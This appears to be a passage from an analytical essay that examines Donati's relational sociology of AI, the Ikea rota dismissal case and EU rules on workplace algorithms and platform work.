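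AI agents can now do much of what Ali does, such as choosing software, writing programs and correcting their own mistakes. It remains unclear whether Ali benefits. Archer says that Ali has no concern for the patients but wants to help because its "employment" depends on helping. If nothing matters to Ali, Homer has a very good assistant but enjoys the good alone, so it is not a relational good as Donati and Archer understand it. Archer's story assumes that Ali wants things and takes responsibility, so it cannot show that a robot would.

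What Archer says about dogs makes this harder for her. She denies that a dog can be a friend in her sense, because owners can observe only its behaviour and cannot establish that it shares their purposes. Homer can also observe only Ali's behaviour. Ali's ability to talk does not establish that it shares his purposes, because a system that simulated friendship would talk too.

In *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking*, Donati replies that Archer, like Baker, thinks the first-person perspective is enough to preserve what is human, and that both neglect relations. This misses much of Archer's argument. In her Vatican chapter, she says that personhood also requires reflexivity and concerns, and that a robot would develop in the opposite order from a child, with the "We" first and the "I" later. She and Donati agree that relations make persons, but disagree about who can enter them.

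### Accepting the risk of other people

In *Post-human sociality* (2019), the sociologist Andrea Maccarini argues that we should neither assume that people can have social relations with machines nor deny it in principle. He is more interested in what people want from such relations, and what they may be trying to escape in their relations with one another.

Maccarini picks out seven features of human relations as we have known them. People cannot be everything to each other, cannot control each other and cannot be in several places at once. They usually know what kind of relationship they are in, and who the other person is in it. Their relations have a history and come to an end, and are sometimes boring or painful. When people question one of these features and build a machine that removes it, Maccarini thinks their relations are on the way to becoming "post-human". He sees a choice between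 "customizing the other" and accepting the risk that the other person will disagree, leave or be dull.

One of Donati's examples is Sanbot, a robot in nurseries in Padua. Teachers report that the children treat it as another child, and that shy children approach it more confidently than they approach their classmates. The teachers find this reassuring. Maccarini wonders whether children who are used to such a companion will find other people boring.

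This is more specific than Donati's criterion, because a nursery can check whether Sanbot ever refuses to play, and whether the shy children later approach a child who might refuse. But we should not regret every escape from the seven features. A woman who leaves a violent husband also refuses to put up with a painful relationship, and she is right to. Maccarini says the features do not define human relations, and they don't work as a list of what makes relations good either.

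The Vatican has since taken a firmer position on what machines are. On 28 January 2025, its Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and its dicastery for culture and education released *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to *AI*, Tornielli's (2025) article in the Vatican newspaper, the note's position is that AI is a tool that performs tasks but does not think, so it is misleading to attribute human characteristics to it. The note also warns against considering AI a person or using it to replace human interactions, according to *The Vatican speaks out artificial intelligence must serve not replace humanity*, by the Italian news agency 9colonne.

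Donati would agree with both warnings. He would probably be less happy with the word "tool", since he thinks a machine can change how its users relate to one another even if they see it as only a tool. The agreement does not show that he influenced the note, because he and the dicasteries draw on the same Catholic tradition.

### Which relations are good?

Donati's criterion works best when people already agree about the relation in question. Hardly anybody thinks distrust between colleagues is good, so a monitoring system that causes it fails the criterion. The criterion is harder to apply to managers of cement firms who collude to fix prices. They may trust each other completely, and they produce and enjoy that trust together. Donati can deny that this trust is a relational good by saying that relational goods must lead to a "virtuous" fulfilment, but then we need to know what virtue is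 before we can apply the criterion.

The same difficulty arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a woman has given up her job to look after her mother, and a robot allows her to go back to work and visit only on Sundays. Her brother thinks the family has lost something precious, while she thinks that she and her mother have finally stopped resenting each other. Both can accept Donati's criterion and still disagree about the robot. Donati also gives no rule for weighing one relation against another, for example if the mother sees less of her daughter but makes friends with a neighbour. Measuring loneliness and time spent with others, as the studies of AI companions did, would help the family, but they couldn't work out from either measure what a daughter owes her mother.

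In *Being Human in a Virtual Society*, Donati proposes to evaluate technologies by "which human relationships they assume and which they produce". Considering the relationships a technology assumes is an improvement, because designers can examine them before anyone has used the machine. A robot that reminds residents to phone their children assumes they have children who will answer. A robot that only offers to talk to residents makes no such assumption, and may suit a home with few visitors.

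The second half is not much more precise than before. Donati wants technologies to increase the "ethical and empathetic sense" of relationships, and not to encourage relationships without human meaning. The word "ethical" rules out the cement managers, but only for someone who already knows that price-fixing is wrong. A section heading in the book reads "Human flourishing consists in enjoying relational goods". In the 2021 chapter, relational goods were those that led to fulfilment. If fulfilment consists in enjoying relational goods, the woman and her brother cannot use either idea to settle their disagreement.

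## What does Donati want organisations and regulators to do?

Donati's main example of a relational evil in an organisation is a dismissal. He writes that on 21 November 2017 Ikea's algorithm fired a 39-year-old worker at a store in a small town near Milan. She was separated from her husband and had two young children, one of them disabled. The algorithm had given her a shift starting at 7 a.m., but she came at 9, as on her old shift, because she had to look after the children and take one of them to therapy. Her manager had said he would consider her situation, but according to Donati the algorithm "worked on its own". He adds that Ikea did not review the decision and went on to dismiss other workers for not complying with the algorithm. He gives no source for this account.

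### What the court found

A labour judge in Milan twice found the dismissal lawful in 2018. In April, the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported, the judge found that Ikea had tried to help the worker when it changed the shifts in June 2017. Managers had asked other coordinators to be flexible and had met 15 of the 17 requests she called essential. Ikea had also given her leave to care for her parents and then her son, and had promoted her to coordinator in the food department, so the judge saw no discrimination. But on two days she had set her own hours without telling her manager, the first time without a specific family need. She had also closed her till to take a break at the restaurant's busiest time.

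The second ruling, in November, added that she had loudly and coarsely told a superior that she was fed up. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the judge noted that the national labour contract lists insubordination with offensive behaviour as a ground for dismissal. But the judge did not make her pay Ikea's legal costs. She had kept to her old shifts partly on the advice of a union representative, and had spoken while facing "objective" difficulties at home and at work.

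Her union, Filcams CGIL, called the dismissal disproportionate and unjust and said it would appeal. Its Milan leader had already criticised the April ruling, telling the news agency ANSA that this was gender discrimination and that the court had put a multinational's interests ahead of a worker's needs. The press does not seem to have reported how any later appeal ended.

So people dismissed her, for reasons that went beyond the 7 a.m. shift. An algorithm did set shifts for Ikea's 6,500 employees in Italy every September and March, according to a La Stampa report quoted by Blitz Quotidiano in November 2017. It used customer flow, staff numbers and each department's needs. But the disputed change came in June, when the worker moved to another department. Managers may have chosen her new hours themselves, or they may have had to fit her into a pattern the software had produced.

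The case still shows how a dispute about a rota can destroy trust. According to The Local's *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother*, the worker said her bosses had given her unwritten assurances of a more flexible schedule and then made no allowances. She kept working her old hours, they gave her a warning, and the dismissal letter followed within weeks. Meeting 15 requests out of 17 may also help less than it sounds, since a parent still has a problem on any day when the shift starts before the school opens. In Donati's terms, a relational evil had arisen between the worker and her managers, and a rota designed around customer numbers may have contributed to it.

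But the Ikea case does not show an algorithm acting without human judgement, though Donati wants it to. He warns that companies will blame algorithms for inhuman decisions, and calls the idea that an algorithm is a person "a convenient managerial fiction". Yet in this case he blames the algorithm himself, and Ikea did not. After the first ruling, the company said that the court had confirmed the legitimacy of "Ikea's decision".

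### Monitoring in British banks

A better example from Donati is a 2017 study of British banks by Knut Laaser and Sharon Bolton. As he summarises it, new technology and stricter performance management made colleagues care less for one another. In branches where managers monitored performance electronically, employees increasingly treated each other as objects, and their relationships became more distant and more prone to conflict.

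For example, a cashier who spends twenty minutes helping a new colleague with a difficult customer has twenty minutes less to meet her own target. If the software records only her sales, her help looks like idleness, and she may soon stop offering it. This is a clear case of a relational evil because it can happen without anyone being unkind.

Donati doesn't say how many branches or employees Laaser and Bolton studied, how they gathered their evidence, or whether they compared monitored branches with others, so we can't tell from his summary how much of the change the technology caused. Individual sales targets could set colleagues against each other even if the manager wrote the figures on a whiteboard. If the targets are the cause, the bank could drop them and keep its computers.

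### Relational steering

Donati recommends relational steering, as in the scenario he prefers for society as a whole. He expects engineers to eventually build AI that takes people's needs and relationships into account, but thinks managers will always have to supervise it and handle the individual cases it cannot.

The Ikea case is awkward for this part of the remedy because the store already had managers who dealt with individual cases. They negotiated with the worker over 17 requests and then dismissed her. Donati could reply that they were not steering relationally, because they were fitting one person into a rota when they should have questioned the rota. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the remedy depend much less on having a human in charge than on what that human is trying to do.

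If makers and users designed a shop's rota software together, the developer would consult the staff whose shifts the software schedules. One of them might mention that their child's nursery opens at half past seven, which a programmer could not learn from customer numbers.

Finally, Donati favours "distributed responsibility" among everyone who produces, distributes and uses a product, but he doesn't say how to divide it. If an algorithm's rota leaves a child without a lift to therapy, the programmer can say head office chose the settings, head office can say the store manager was free to change them, and the manager can say she didn't know how. Unless somebody decides beforehand who must answer for what, sharing responsibility could make it easier to blame the algorithm.

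### Observation, diagnosis, guidance

Donati's procedure for steering an organisation is ODG, short for observation, diagnosis and guidance. For details he refers readers to a book he published in 1991, so the procedure is much older than the machines to which he now applies it. It has three steps:

1. **Observation.** Those in charge define the problem that the AI is to solve as one that depends on a context of relations. They look mainly at groups and organisations, the level between individuals and society as a whole, because relational goods can arise there.
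2. **Diagnosis.** They establish whether the AI's effects on those relations are satisfactory, which means finding out whether it contributes to relational goods or to relational evils.
3. **Guidance.** They change the AI and the way it works so that people can manage their relations themselves and produce relational goods.

Suppose staff at a shop often arrive late. A manager using ODG would first find out who takes whose children where and who covers for whom, instead of counting each person's late mornings. She would then check whether the rota had made colleagues more willing to swap shifts or to report one another. If they had begun to report one another, she might have the software changed to let any two of them swap shifts without asking her.

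This is sensible, and many good managers do something like it without calling it ODG. Donati's more ambitious claims are less clear. He compares the people involved to an orchestra or a sports team, in which everyone follows a cooperative norm. He wants that norm built into the AI as a basic standard, but doesn't say what it would look like as an instruction to a machine. He also says the result would be non-hierarchical, but orchestras have conductors and teams have coaches who drop players. A shop has somebody who can dismiss people, and Donati doesn't explain how ODG would work when that person and an employee want different things.

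### The self-driving car

Donati illustrates ODG with a self-driving car. The car's AI has to detect the objects and people around it and assess their relation to the person in the driver's seat, so that this person can step in when something unpredictable happens. The three steps take on new meanings in this example.

| Step | In an organisation | In the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Observation** | People define a problem in terms of their relations | The AI calculates the relations around the car and how they may soon develop |
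| **Diagnosis** | People judge whether the AI produces relational goods or evils | The AI detects possible collisions |
| **Guidance** | People change the AI | The AI adjusts those relations to make driving safer |

For a self-driving car, a "relation" is mostly a matter of distance and speed. The car has such a relation even with a lamp post, and it involves no trust or friendship. The AI also observes and corrects the traffic, whereas in an organisation people observe and correct the AI. Any self-driving car has to detect what is around it, predict what will move and plan a route, so by this standard every working model already follows ODG, even if it makes its passengers' lives lonelier.

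A driverless car could also illustrate human relations. At a crossing without lights, a pedestrian and a driver often look at each other, and one waves the other on. This can't happen if the car has no driver. Observation would mean noticing that people decide between themselves who goes first, and diagnosis would mean finding out whether they still do so on streets where many cars are driverless. Guidance might mean adding a signal to these cars or keeping them off some streets.

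Donati says that companies also need AI with similar abilities, which would regulate the relations between producers, distributors and consumers. He admits, "I do not know practical examples already in place". An earlier footnote cites the journal *Relational Social Work* for practical examples of relational steering, but judging by the journal's title, these come from social work. ODG was therefore an untested proposal for AI when he published it.

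### Teubner's coexisting norms

Donati also considers what to do when an organisation's norms conflict. In 2002, the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner argued that outsourcing, franchising and similar arrangements were blurring the boundaries of organisations, making it unclear who belonged to them. As Donati presents it, Teubner's solution is to let different norms apply in different domains, under general rules that keep them from conflicting.

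For example, a hospital might hire a cleaning firm whose software allows eight minutes for each room. The firm's norm is efficiency and the hospital's is care. Under an arrangement like Teubner's, both could keep their norms while following a general rule that a cleaner may always stay with a patient who needs help.

Donati thinks this is unworkable in a society governed by the digital matrix. He compares it to a form of multiculturalism that ignores what lies between groups with incompatible norms. In the hospital, a cleaner talking to a frightened patient in the ninth minute belongs to both domains at once, so knowing that each has its own norm does not help her. Donati also objects that Teubner does not consider how far hybridisation can go or how much it may change human beings.

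The objection holds against rules that only keep domains apart, but the general rule in the example applies where the domains meet and specifies what the cleaner may do. Donati would presumably prefer the hospital, the firm and the cleaners to work out their relations together. This may be better when they can agree, but general rules are most useful when people can't. Donati grants that a solution of this kind worked in the seventeenth century, even though Europeans had been killing one another over religion.

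### Three lists of principles

Donati then turns to regulators and reproduces three lists of principles:

- **The EU's expert group on AI** set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.
- **A 2016 study for the European Parliament** by Nathalie Nevejans proposed principles for robotics, which Donati restates as eight rules for information technology in general. They include protecting people from harm, protecting their privacy, giving them equal access and controlling technologies that modify the body or mind.
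- **A House of Lords committee** proposed five principles in 2018. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and not diminish people's data rights or privacy. Citizens should have a right to education that lets them flourish alongside it, and nobody should give it autonomous power to "hurt, destroy, or deceive" people.

Donati cites the wrong document for the seven requirements. His reference list gives the expert group's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy AI* and dates it 2018. The group set out the requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, and published the recommendations in June 2019. The error doesn't affect his argument.

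Donati thinks all three lists are important but "risk being just like wishful thinking". He says they are hard to implement without a clear idea of what a human being is, and that they take too little account of people's relations. The second complaint is not entirely fair. One of the eight rules, as he words it, is to prevent the use of technology "to promote the loss of social ties". Another is meant to keep groups from feeling alienated. The Lords' committee also mentioned the data rights of families and communities, as well as individuals.

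ODG is more specific than these lists about what an organisation should examine. A company could check its rota software for safety, privacy and fairness without noticing that colleagues had stopped covering for one another. With ODG, it would look for that change, and it would find out how the software affects people before altering it.

In most other respects ODG is no more specific, and sometimes less. An inspector can get a yes-or-no answer on whether a machine has the power to hurt someone without human approval, but ODG includes no measure of trust, no threshold at which a company must act and no penalty if it does nothing. It also doesn't settle the disagreements that Donati's criterion leaves open, so his charge of wishful thinking applies to his own proposal as well.

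### What the law now requires

None of the three lists was legally binding. Since then, the EU has adopted two laws that cover part of what Donati wants.

The first is the AI Act of 2024, which classes many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor how they work, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, according to a paragraph quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

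Employers do not have to comply with these duties yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the compliance date for AI in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The word "authority" matters for Donati's proposal because a supervisor who sees that a rota is harming someone can do little without the power to change it. The Act thus secures something close to his managers who handle difficult cases. It does much less for joint design. Employers must tell workers about a high-risk system, but this duty alone doesn't require them to ask for workers' views. The European Commission's *Recital 92* states that the Act leaves intact any duties to consult workers under other laws, so how much say workers get depends largely on those laws. It is also uncertain whether the Act would cover a rota like Ikea's, since software that only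 follows rules written by people may not count as AI under it.

The second law is the Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, which protects people who find work through apps. These workers would have given Donati a better example than Ikea did. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe companies that use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and some can lose their income overnight when a company deactivates their accounts.

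The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account. This requirement rules out the kind of dismissal Donati describes, in which an algorithm acts alone. Workers also gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A courier whose account closes overnight can therefore demand that a person look at the case.

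The directive would not have saved the Ikea worker's job, because it doesn't cover shops, and in any case people decided to dismiss her and a judge reviewed their decision. A rule that a human must decide doesn't determine what the human should take into account. A manager could approve every dismissal the software suggests, or could spend a week finding out why a courier had been late and still dismiss him.

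Two other provisions of the directive come closer to Donati's concern with relations. One creates what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls a "rebuttable presumption of employment". If the facts suggest that a platform controls its workers as an employer would, the law treats them as employees unless the platform proves otherwise. This can change a courier's relation to the company, with consequences such as sick pay, even if the app stays the same. The other requires platforms to give workers a private and secure way to contact one another. Couriers who have only passed each other on the road could use it to compare pay or find someone to cover a shift.

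These rights depend on national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, for the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some other countries plan to weaken their labour laws.
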